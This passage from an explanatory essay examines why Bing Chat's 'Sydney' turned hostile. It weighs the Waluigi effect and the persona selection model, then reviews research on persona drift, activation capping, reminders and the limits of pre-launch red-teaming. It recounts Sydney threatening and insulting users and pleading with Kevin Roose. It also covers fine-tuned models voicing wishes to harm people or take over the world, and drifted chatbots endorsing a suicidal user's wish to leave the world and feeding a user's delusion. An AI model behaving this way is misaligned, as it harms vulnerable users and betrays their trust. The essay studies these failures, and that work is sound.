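Nardo's second claim in the essay is that the longer people talk to a model, the more likely it is to get stuck as a villain. Nardo reasoned that a polite character is always polite, while a villain in disguise is sometimes polite and sometimes rude, so one rude reply permanently rules out the polite character but no number of polite replies can rule out the villain. As an example, Nardo cited Bing Chat, which supposedly turned rude but never turned polite again.

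A commenter found a mistake in the argument. Imagine a polite character that always writes polite replies and a hidden villain that is rude half the time, and suppose each is equally likely at the start. Every polite reply is twice as likely from the polite character, so it halves the odds of the villain. After $n$ polite replies, the chance that the next one is rude is

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2^{n}+1}.$$

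If a model is equally likely to play a character who is always polite or a villain who is rude in half of its replies, the chance that its first reply is rude is 1 in 4. The chance that the next reply is rude falls to 1 in 66 after five polite replies and 1 in 2,050 after ten. Over a long conversation, the chance of seeing at least one rude reply approaches 50 percent but can't exceed it, because half the time the model is playing the polite character.

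Others defended part of the claim by pointing to the model's limited memory. If it can consider only the last ten replies, the chance of a rude one never falls below 1 in 2,050, so one will eventually appear. In this example, though, it takes about 1,400 more replies after the first ten polite ones before a rude reply is more likely than not to have appeared. That doesn't help explain quarrels that began within a handful of messages.

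The example leads to the opposite prediction from Microsoft's account of the trouble. If a disguised villain were the cause, and users did nothing to provoke it, a conversation that had stayed civil would become safer with each turn.

Nardo conceded that the commenter might be right about the mathematics, and later wrote that the change to a villain was not inevitable. Models can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly.

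The claim that a villain stays for good assumes that the polite character is never rude, but real polite people sometimes are. Suppose the polite character is rude in one reply out of a hundred, and the villain in half of its replies. If the two were equally likely to be speaking at first, one rude reply makes the villain fifty times as likely as the polite character. It then takes about six polite replies to make the polite character the more likely speaker again, so recovery is slow but possible.

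The published conversations don't show that the change to a villain is permanent either. Bing Chat turned friendly again after its quarrel with Roose, and it dropped the subject of love when he asked about rakes. No polite reply could count against the theory if a defender can say that the villain was just being polite for a while. The examples Nardo relied on were also likely to end at the worst moment, because people who post a quarrel have little reason to include a dull reconciliation.

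More recently, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied where conversations settle when nobody steers them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, they had pairs of chatbots debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When both sides were copies of one model, the conversations drifted toward a style characteristic of that model. Its final replies resembled one another more than those of the most similar other model. This still happened when the researchers told both copies to discuss the topic without taking sides.

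So models do have something like states that they fall into, but these differ from one model to another and need not be villainous. Ko and Geiping cite a finding by Anthropic that in more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the two moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. Neither study trained a model to be polite and then looked for its opposite, so neither directly tests the Waluigi effect. But the repeated drift toward gratitude is hard to reconcile with the theory that characters typically collapse into their villains.

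### A character with most of the details missing

The Waluigi effect depends on training having created a definite polite character for a villain to reverse. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, doubts that such a character ever existed. As Ko and Geiping summarize the argument, developers asked models to play an assistant that nobody had coherently defined, and the models filled the gaps with patterns from their training. One reader of *the void* added in a comment that models fill some of these gaps with whatever people say about how language models behave.

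This fits Bing Chat in one way that the other theories do not. Microsoft's rules described Sydney as positive and entertaining and listed what Sydney must refuse to do. As far as the leaked text shows, they did not cover how Sydney reacts to being corrected, insulted or told that it forgets everything. The model also had few real examples to copy. OpenAI had shared it with Microsoft months before ChatGPT came out, so at that point it could not have learned from ChatGPT's conversations how a modern assistant responds to an insult. It could have learned how to react from fiction and human quarrels instead.

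On this account, there may be no definite answer to whether Sydney meant its threats, even if the question is only about the character. If a novelist has never decided whether a minor character is a liar, there is no fact about whether he was lying in chapter two. Different conversations could fill in Sydney's character differently, which might be why it was wounded with one user, vengeful with another and lovesick with Roose. But this only redescribes Sydney's behaviour unless it can be used to predict what would change that behaviour.

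If models fill the gaps with descriptions of AI in their training text, then changing those descriptions should change the assistant. Tice and colleagues tested this in 2026, according to Marks and colleagues. The resulting assistant behaved worse when they increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly, and better when they increased the share that described AI systems behaving well.

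The experiment also bears on a disagreement between nostalgebraist and Hubinger. Hubinger agreed with nearly all of nostalgebraist's essay, but not that talking about possible future alignment problems has a substantial effect. The experiment shows that such text can matter when researchers deliberately add more of it. It doesn't show how much the ordinary amount matters, which is what the two disagree about, or what text Bing Chat was trained on.

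### The persona selection model

Anthropic's persona selection model is the most developed of these accounts and has the most evidence behind it. Its basic claim, that training picks out and refines one of the many characters a model can write, is close to what Janus and others had said before the launch. Anthropic's account adds a rule for predicting the effects of training. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for a given training example, what sort of character would give that reply to that message. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character, even in unrelated situations.

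Several experiments fit this rule. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write computer code with security holes in response to ordinary requests. The model then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. A programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably not a nice person in other respects, and the model seems to have generalized accordingly. The broader hostility did not appear when researchers trained on the same code but changed the users' messages to ask for insecure code, so that the programmer was only doing as asked.

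Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin speaking. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, so a description of a character was enough to change how the model played it.

The theory would have failed these tests if bad code had led only to more bad code, or if the users' messages had made no difference. But most of the results came before Marks and colleagues named the theory, and the insecure-code result surprised researchers when it appeared, so the theory explains that result better than it predicted it.

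The theory is also hard to test when a model does something no person would. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, agreed in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then apologized. Marks and colleagues think the model was trying to write a consistent character and failing. They may be right, but if every strange reply counts as a badly written character, hardly any reply can count against the theory. Bing Chat's repeated questions to Roose could likewise have come from a lovesick character or from a model stuck in a loop.

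The theory predicts that training a model to protect its instructions by falsely denying knowledge of them will make its character more willing to lie in general. Training it to say that it can't discuss them should not have this effect. Sydney usually said that its rules were confidential, which is the honest way to refuse, but it was also instructed to hide its own name. It is unknown whether Microsoft's training examples included false denials.

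#### Is there anyone behind the character?

The theory that the assistant is a character leaves open whether something other than the character has aims. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", a monster from horror fiction that wears the friendly assistant as a mask and has its own purposes. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between characters to pursue a goal none of them has. For instance, a model trained to keep people talking might try one character after another until the user stays. Sydney's pleading with Roose could look like this, but nothing published shows that Microsoft trained the model to prolong conversations.

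The observations that bear on these possibilities all come from later models. If a hidden agent were always at work, signs of it might appear when the model is not playing the assistant. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, but left out the formatting that usually indicates a conversation. The model treated the words as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file, without writing a poem or pursuing any goal.

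Another experiment points the other way. The researchers wrote a user message telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide its task. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model finish it. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Over 50 variations it generally favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred, while the base model mostly treated the coin as fair. The assistant's preferences had influenced what it wrote as the user. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like these settle the matter.

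Researchers can now also look inside a model for the difference between performing and planning, which nobody knew how to do in 2023. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly hostile after training on a narrow task. They found a pattern of internal activity that made the models more hostile when turned up and suppressed the hostility when turned down. The same pattern appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. This supports the idea that a hostile assistant is built from characters the model had read about. It also means that an observer can't tell from this pattern alone whether a model is quoting a villain or behaving like one.

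Microsoft and OpenAI have never released the weights of the model that threatened von Hagen and Lazar, so nobody outside the two companies can run such experiments on it.

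## What have experiments since measured about assistants drifting from their persona?

Since 2024, researchers have used models they can run themselves to measure how chatbots change over a conversation. They call a gradual move away from the character set by training or instructions "persona drift". Their results can be used to test Microsoft's claim that long conversations caused Bing Chat's trouble. If length alone causes drift, chatbots should drift about equally in conversations of the same length, whatever the topic. If the topic matters more, a chatbot should stay in character through a long conversation about code but might drift during a shorter one about its feelings.

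In some of these experiments, researchers give a chatbot a character in its system prompt and check whether it stays in character. In others, they give it no instructions and check whether it keeps behaving like the assistant its developers trained. Both kinds are relevant to Bing Chat, because its metaprompt described Sydney and its model had also received some fine-tuning.

### Early measurements

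*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompts. The researchers had two copies of one model talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own instruction. One copy might have to reply in French, while the other had to be joyful about everything. After the conversation, the researchers went back to each round, replaced the message with a test question, and had the model answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, for instance by how confident a language detector was that the answer was in French.

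A paper first released in 2024 as *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* describes 200 conversations between two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta. Each copy was given an instruction picked at random from 100 written for the study. Within eight rounds, the copies followed their own instructions significantly less well. Each also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never read, by picking it up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The paper first called this "persona drift" and later "instruction drift". The later term is more accurate, because a model that stops replying in French has not necessarily changed its character.

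The researchers suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. For every new token, a component called an attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i},$$

where $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ when the model is writing token $t$, and $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the system prompt. If a head spread its weight evenly, this share would fall steadily as the text grew, just as the metaprompt's share of the words fell from a third to a tenth in the imagined conversation about Lisbon. In LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, the share instead stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. New text from the other speaker seemed to weaken the instructions more than length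 did.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The pattern comes from one attention head over 12 conversations, and Li and colleagues presented the link to drift as a hypothesis. The explanation fits Kevin Roose's conversation in one respect, since Bing Chat kept its codename confidential at the start and volunteered it in reply to his 44th message. But that reply also repeated four adjectives from the metaprompt, so the hidden rules were still influencing what the model wrote.

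In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a model's character changes during a conversation. They compared nine models from four families, without assigning any of them a persona. Two copies of each model discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death, that psychologists had devised to make strangers feel close. The models filled in 14 psychological questionnaires after 12, 24 and 36 themes, and the researchers checked whether the scores had changed.

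In every family of open models, the smallest model drifted least. LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters showed no significant change on 23 of the 40 scales, compared with 6 for the 70-billion version, 7 for the 405-billion version and 5 for GPT-4o. Among the LLaMA models, drift did not rise further between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters.

The small models were steady partly because they often declined to talk about themselves, saying they were AIs. The larger ones invented memories and feelings, which stayed in the context, where they could shape later answers. Bing Chat did something similar when it invented three developers for Roose and then built a grievance on them. The result somewhat supports Evan Hubinger's suggestion that a larger model might be harder to keep in character. But the study measured questionnaire answers, and a model whose extraversion or empathy score changes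 does not necessarily become hostile.

### Locating the assistant inside a model

Questionnaires and test questions show what a model writes. *The Assistant Axis* also measured what was happening inside it, in its activations, which are the numbers a model computes while it processes each token. The study used three open models: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. For each of them, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separates the ordinary assistant from other characters:

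1. They drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It gave another 1,200 answers as its ordinary self.
3. A second model read the answers, and the researchers threw out those that did not play the role.
4. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers, which produced one list of numbers, or vector, for each role and one for the default assistant.
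5. They subtracted the average of the role vectors from the assistant's vector.

The last step gives the axis:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}.$$

To place any later reply on the axis, they averaged its activations to get $h$ and calculated the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$. This number is high when the model is acting like its usual assistant and low when it is not.

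One could calculate such a difference for any two sets of answers, so the researchers checked whether this one was meaningful. Without using the assistant's vector, they looked for the direction along which the roles differed most and found nearly the same one in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. They also changed the activations directly. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more willing to claim a human name and a birthplace, and pushing harder often produced mystical prose. Pushing it toward the assistant end made it less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told it to play a villain.

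The axis also affects base models. When the researchers pushed base versions of Gemma and Llama toward the assistant end and had them complete sentences about their purpose, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This fits the simulator theory, in which fine-tuning picks out and adjusts a character that the model could already write.

Persona vectors, an earlier technique that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure individual traits instead. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and compares the average activations of two groups of answers that contrast in that trait. The difference is the trait's vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait without retraining.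 Developers can also use the vector to monitor the trait during a conversation or to check whether fine-tuning has accidentally changed it. According to *The Assistant Axis*, Chen and colleagues applied the method to traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

For a chatbot like Sydney, the two measurements would complement each other. Researchers found that angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, though the demon gives more harmful answers. A low position on the axis therefore shows that a model has left its usual character but not whether the new one is dangerous, which a vector for hostility might show.

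### Conversations of the same length on different topics

The axis let the researchers follow drift from one reply to the next. They chose four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, something like therapy, and philosophical discussion about AI. For each kind they invented five users and 20 topics per user, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the users, and the chatbot under test had no system prompt.

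The chatbots drifted slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed within the assistant's normal range. They drifted much further in the therapy and philosophy conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. Length cannot explain the difference, since the conversations had the same maximum length.

The researchers also grouped about 15,000 user messages by meaning to see which kinds came before the lowest and highest positions. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice kept the chatbot in character. It drifted out of character after users confided something painful, pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what existing felt like, or asked for writing in a distinctive voice.

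These results show which messages cause drift but not why. One plausible reason is that a request for a checklist has an obvious answer in an assistant's style, while a demand to describe one's inner life calls for a speaker who has one. A model's training data contains many such speakers, in novels, diaries and poems, and few of them sound like assistants.

The meaning of a user's message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. The researchers concluded that a chatbot's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. But messages about code come mainly from coding conversations, where nearly all replies lie near the assistant end, so the 53 to 77 percent may partly reflect the topic of the whole conversation.

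Some of the study's cases resemble Roose's evening with Bing Chat. When a simulated user grew attached to Llama, the chatbot first described itself as a provider of assistance, but then claimed that it had never met anyone like the user. It later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind, without recognising an emergency. Qwen promised another isolated user, "I will be with you forever". A third user came to believe they had discovered a new theory of machine consciousness, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user said their family was worried.

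A model that has drifted can also return to its assistant persona. The researchers told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations moved back into the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials. Bing Chat similarly stopped talking about love when Roose asked about rakes, but it soon started again.

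To measure how drift relates to harm, the researchers had a model answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and then asked it something harmful, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Answers near the assistant end almost never led to harmful ones. Answers far from it did not always lead to harmful ones either, because some of the other characters were harmless too.

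This evidence has gaps. None of the three models was among the strongest of its time. Real people might not confide in a chatbot as the simulated ones did, though the researchers read the transcripts to check that they seemed natural. The researchers did not include arguments over facts among their topics, so the experiment provides little evidence about Bing Chat's argument with a man over what year it was.

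### Thousands of steps of coding

If length alone causes drift, drift should also appear in long enough coding sessions. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real work sessions between people and AI agents in *CONTEXTECHO*, mostly for programming. The session they studied most closely contained 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, including running commands and reading files.

They paused this session at 12 points. Each time, they copied the model's context, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence later ones. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how much they sounded like the usual assistant. An answer that denied having preferences scored high, and one that just said "Python" scored low.

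The researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same arrangement of turns. The drift gap at position $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = \text{mean score after filler} - \text{mean score after the real session}.$$

A positive gap cannot come from length alone, because the two contexts are equally long.

Of the 23 models tested on this session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 on five questions about coding. The models differed a great deal, even within one company. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 was close to zero. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 1.20 and GPT-6 showed almost no drift.

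In the larger set of sessions, the gap was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Text from an unrelated session had about the same effect as text from the model's own session. Reading real technical work shifted the models' manner quickly, and thousands of further steps did not add to the shift. The shift remained when the software summarized the earlier part of a session, as coding agents do when the context fills up. Over 169 such summaries, the average change was only 0.03 points.

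The size of the effect depends on which model does the scoring. With one judge, the average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.165, but judges from five model families disagreed about whether the average was positive or negative. Ding and colleagues therefore put more weight on measures that need no judge, such as how often an answer hedges. They also asked the models to write a single computer command with no introduction or formatting. After the coding session, four Anthropic models often broke this instruction, and some models from other companies wrote replies at least ten times as long as their replies after filler.

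This result does not necessarily contradict the finding in *The Assistant Axis* that coding keeps a model in character, because the two studies measured different things. A model that names Python as its favourite language has become more informal, but when asked who it is, it still usually answers correctly, and it can be very close to the assistant end of the axis. Ding and colleagues tested for a link by pushing a model along one such internal direction, but this did not restore its score.

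Most of the models were also reading a transcript that Claude had written. A model from another company might have been copying Claude's style, and might not have drifted if it had read a transcript of its own. Sessions from OpenAI's Codex produced about half as much drift in the same model.

### The other speaker

In an ordinary conversation, about half the turns come from somebody else. Ko and Geiping had found that two copies of one model drift toward a style of their own, and they also paired different models in their 20-turn debates. They converted each model's final reply into numbers representing its meaning and style, and compared it with that model's end point when it talked to a copy of itself. On their scale, 0 means the partner did not move the model toward the partner's usual end point, and 1 means it moved the model all the way there.

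GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.665 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.266. Across 17 pairs, the final replies of the models in a pair were on average 23.6 percent closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. Specific habits also spread. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners started doing so more. Partners of GPT-4o mini became more flattering.

This supports Microsoft's claim that the chatbot copied the tone of the messages it received. It also shows that a model can be stable in one setting and not in another, because the model that gave way least to a debating partner was among those that changed most after a coding session.

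Copying explains gradual imitation better than it explains Sydney's worst replies, such as the insults in the *Avatar* argument. The debates were also between chatbots, which can reinforce each other's habits for 20 turns without either of them changing the subject or ending the conversation.

### Keeping a persona in place

If models drift because they give too little attention to their instructions, one remedy is to increase that attention directly. Li and colleagues proposed a method called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest so that the shares still add up to 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 10 percent becomes about 32 percent.

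Split-softmax made the model follow its instructions better but lowered its score on a standard test of general knowledge, and stronger interventions lowered the score more. For a given drop in score, the model followed its instructions at least as well with split-softmax as with either of the two alternatives tested. One alternative, repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, worked better late in the conversation but used up space in the context.

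Activation capping, the remedy in *The Assistant Axis*, intervenes only when the model has moved too far from the assistant. The researchers set a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection and replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0),$$

with $v$ scaled to length 1. If the minimum is 10 and the projection is 14, nothing changes. If the projection is 4, the formula adds $6v$ and brings it up to 10. They applied this to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

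With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent when prompts told the model to play a villain. It did not lower the models' overall results on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers chose those settings based on these same measures, so the results may make the method look better than it is. Capping could also have drawbacks that the four tests don't measure, for instance in fiction, where users want the model to take on another persona.

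When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Llama recognised the suicidal user's distress, and Qwen stopped encouraging the user who had a theory of consciousness. They reused the original user messages, so they did not find out how a person would have responded to the better replies.

Both methods require access to the model's internals, but anyone who can add text to a conversation can try a reminder. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange of about 78 tokens that told the model it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences and showed it a correctly formatted command. This brought nearly all the models they tried it on back to the top of the scale on the coding questions. But the reminder practically supplied the answers, since the judge gave high marks for disclaiming preferences. On other formatting tasks, an exchange that did not mention the persona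 worked just as well.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues examined what a reminder should contain and when to give it. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each, in which four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, the same four models rated how strongly the student's symptoms came across, on a scale from 0 to 54. The table shows the average ratings and how much each intervention slowed the decline after the second rating, the earliest point for any intervention.

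| Intervention | First rating | Last rating | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Brief reminder, on a schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Brief reminder, when ratings drifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description of the student, on a schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description, when ratings drifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about the behaviour that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

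Without further instructions, the symptoms almost vanished within 14 replies. Repeating the full description worked somewhat better than giving a brief reminder. Waiting to intervene until the ratings had drifted worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. The best method used another model to compare recent behaviour with the first rating for each symptom and write a new instruction.

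The 87 percent figure overstates how well that method preserved the student, because it leaves out the drop before the first intervention. Over the whole conversation, the average rating fell by 7.7 points with the method and 19.9 without it, so the method reduced the decline by about 61 percent. The model that wrote the instructions was also given the ratings that the researchers later used to measure success, so it could tailor the instructions to them.

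Reminders like these put the persona back into the conversation, which may not be the same as keeping it in the system prompt. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) separates the two by studying agents whose persona is no longer in the system prompt but is still described in the earlier conversation. Such an agent might be able to talk about its persona without playing it.

All of these remedies return a model to a character someone has already chosen. Microsoft's problem was an unusual character that kept appearing, rather than one that faded, as in the study of student personas. Repeating Sydney's metaprompt every few turns would have reinforced the ban on disclosing its rules, but also the request for entertaining replies and the statement that Sydney was not an assistant.

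### Was length the cause?

The clearest evidence that conversation length matters comes from assigned characters. LLaMA2 drifted from its instructions within eight rounds, and the simulated student's symptoms kept fading up to the last message. Copies of one model in debate also started out alike and moved toward their characteristic styles over many turns. But the researchers never lengthened a conversation without adding new content, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of turns from the effect of their content.

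Experiments that separate a conversation's length from its content are evidence against length alone causing drift. After the same number of turns, the assistant's persona differed between coding and therapy conversations. Filler as long as a real coding session did not have the same effect as the session, and a tenth of a session had at least as much effect as the whole.

The length of a conversation can still matter when its topic causes drift. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) analysed 449 sessions with voice assistants for the care of older adults. It counted replies in which the assistant departed from its function, boundaries or proper procedure, which is not the same as a change of persona. In sessions about physical wellness, these departures rose from 3 percent of replies in the first tenth of the session to 38 percent a little after the middle. In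 sessions where people explored their past, they never exceeded 6 percent in any tenth.

No study has measured what share of drift comes from a conversation's length and what share from its topic, and the voice sessions suggest that these shares may not be fixed. A limit on turns would prevent some drift by giving a difficult topic less time to have its effect, but it would not help with a chatbot that changes in its first few replies.

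Roose's conversation was very long and included nearly everything that moved the models in *The Assistant Axis* away from the assistant persona, including questions about hidden feelings and pressure to drop the usual caution. Matt O'Brien's questions about the chatbot's mistakes are a milder case of asking a model to reflect on itself. Topic explains both conversations better than length does, though length probably contributed in Roose's case. Neither topic nor length explains the *Avatar* argument, which was short and arose from a request for a cinema listing, the sort of practical request that kept the tested models in character.

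These results don't give an estimate for Bing Chat because models differ too much. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 came out near opposite ends of the range after the same kind of coding session, and nobody knows where an early GPT-4 would have fallen. The experiments also left out features of Bing Chat, such as a search engine that could put reports of the chatbot's own behaviour into its context. They measured drift through replies in the wrong language, changed questionnaire scores, stated preferences, fading symptoms and shifts in activations, and none counted threats against users.

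"Drift" may not be the right word for what happened to Sydney. *The Assistant Axis* measured how far models with no system prompt moved from their default assistant persona. Bing Chat started every conversation with instructions to be entertaining and not to call itself an assistant, and it had also been fine-tuned in ways Microsoft has never described. It may have started near the assistant end of the axis and moved away as people talked to it, or it may already have been partway along the axis in its first reply. Determining which happened would require the activations from its opening replies, which only someone with the model's weights could compute.

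## What had testing before the launch covered, and what did it miss?

Microsoft and OpenAI, which had the model's weights, tested it for several months before the launch on 7 February 2023. As far as the published record shows, their testers concentrated on whether people could use the chatbot to do harm, whether its answers were accurate and whether outsiders could break its defences. They paid less attention to how it would treat someone who argued with it or asked about its feelings. Yet a user in India had already reported hostile replies on Microsoft's support forum, and OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft that the model needed more training.

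### What the testers looked for

Sarah Bird of Microsoft said in the launch presentation that she had been one of the first people to use the model. She belonged to a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail. Microsoft and OpenAI had formed the team to understand the new technology, and Microsoft later said this work began in late summer 2022. The team tested the model without added safeguards, trying to get harmful replies, looking for ways people might misuse it, and noting what it could and could not do.

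OpenAI also gave outside specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks access to early versions of GPT-4, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023). Another outside tester, Nathan Labenz, recalled in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* that OpenAI supplied a "safety" version it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but that it did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. Labenz told OpenAI that he supported launching GPT-4 because he expected the good to outweigh the bad, but that the company did not have the model "anywhere close to under control". He was judging OpenAI's test versions, which may have differed from the one Microsoft put into Bing.

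These testers were checking what a malicious person could get from the model. With Bing Chat, the problem was often that the chatbot became hostile to someone who meant no harm. For example, it told a man looking for a cinema that he had not been a good user. A model could behave this way even if it refused every question about weapons.

Microsoft then tested the whole search product. A team from several disciplines red-teamed it in numerous rounds to learn how attackers might exploit it. Other testers looked for weaknesses without trying to break it. They were the most likely to see an ordinary conversation go wrong, but Microsoft has not published how many there were, how long they talked to the chatbot or what they found.

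Red-teaming can show that a failure is possible, but it is a poor way to find out how common the failure is. For that, Microsoft built a partly automated system:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to a particular kind of harm.
2. A language model followed a template, played the user and talked to Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations as harmful or not. It followed guidelines adapted from those that expert linguists use, and Microsoft refined them until the model's labels largely agreed with people's.
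4. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided that harm.

This description dates from April 2023 and covers an updated version of the system. At the launch, Bird said that the model had played a hostile user in thousands of conversations, so some version existed by then.

A template covers only harms that its author has thought of. The measures Microsoft names are for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), harmful content, and ungrounded content (statements that the sources do not support). An insult might count as harmful content, but a declaration of love probably would not. Checking the model's labels against human experts' labels doesn't solve this, since both follow the same guidelines. If the guidelines don't cover a chatbot that takes offence at being corrected, the two sets of labels can match perfectly and still miss that behaviour.

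Accounts differ on how the model was trained for safety. Bird mentioned only fine-tuning, but The New Yorker reported in December 2023, in an article told largely from Microsoft's side, that the work had included RLHF. That would count against Gwern Branwen's guess that the launch model had received little or no RLHF, though it would not show how much the model had received.

When the hostile conversations appeared, Mikhail Parakhin wrote on Twitter that "this angle of attack was a genuine surprise". He said his team had been focusing on "accuracy, RAI [responsible AI] issues, security", which matches the measures Microsoft later described. Kevin Liu could be called an attacker because he set out to extract the hidden rules, but the man who wanted to see *Avatar* was not attacking the chatbot.

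### How many tests does a rare failure need?

Testers can look for the right failure and still miss it because it is rare. Suppose a chatbot turns hostile in a share $p$ of all conversations, and testers hold $n$ conversations that are a fair sample of what users will do. The chance that every one of them goes well is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

If one conversation in 10,000 turns hostile, 1,000 test conversations have about a 90 percent chance of including no hostile ones. A million conversations after the launch would include about 100. Testers could therefore have done their job properly and found no problems, and a hundred users could still have been angered or frightened within days.

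The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when every test passes. Setting the chance of no failures to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives roughly $3/n$, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 tests. If the true rate were higher than that, 1,000 tests would all pass less than one time in twenty, so testers can rule out higher rates with 95 percent confidence. They can't rule out lower ones, and even a rate just under 0.3 percent would mean nearly 3,000 failures in a million conversations.

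| Tests, all without a failure | Chance of this result if 1 in 10,000 conversations turns hostile | Highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence | Hostile conversations per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% | 100 |

Bird's "thousands" of simulated conversations would fall somewhere around the middle rows of the table. The true rate for Bing Chat is unknown, so the table can't show whether Microsoft was unlucky. It does show that a few thousand tests could have found no problems and the events of February could still have happened.

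This arithmetic favours Microsoft's view that some failures appear only in public use, but it assumes that testers pick conversations at random, and they don't have to. Suppose that in one conversation in 1,000 the user corrects the chatbot and refuses to back down, and that the chatbot turns hostile in a tenth of those conversations and in no others. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 random conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the problem, but only about 30 if they corrected the chatbot and refused to back down in every one.

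Marcus Hutchins asked about another film and got an argument like the one about *Avatar* in far fewer than 30,000 attempts. People who tried the same and failed may not have posted the result, but his success suggests that hostility was much more common in conversations like these than in general.

Testers also have to recognise a failure when one occurs. Suppose hostile conversations are ten times as common, at 1 in 1,000, but the labelling guidelines catch only a fifth of them. A thousand random tests would contain one hostile conversation on average, but there would be an 82 percent chance that none would be flagged.

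Short tests cannot reveal a failure that begins late in a conversation, however many are run. Microsoft has not said how long its simulated conversations were. It wrote that it learned of the trouble with very long sessions "during the preview period", which suggests that few of its tests had run that long.

### Arguments and personal conversations

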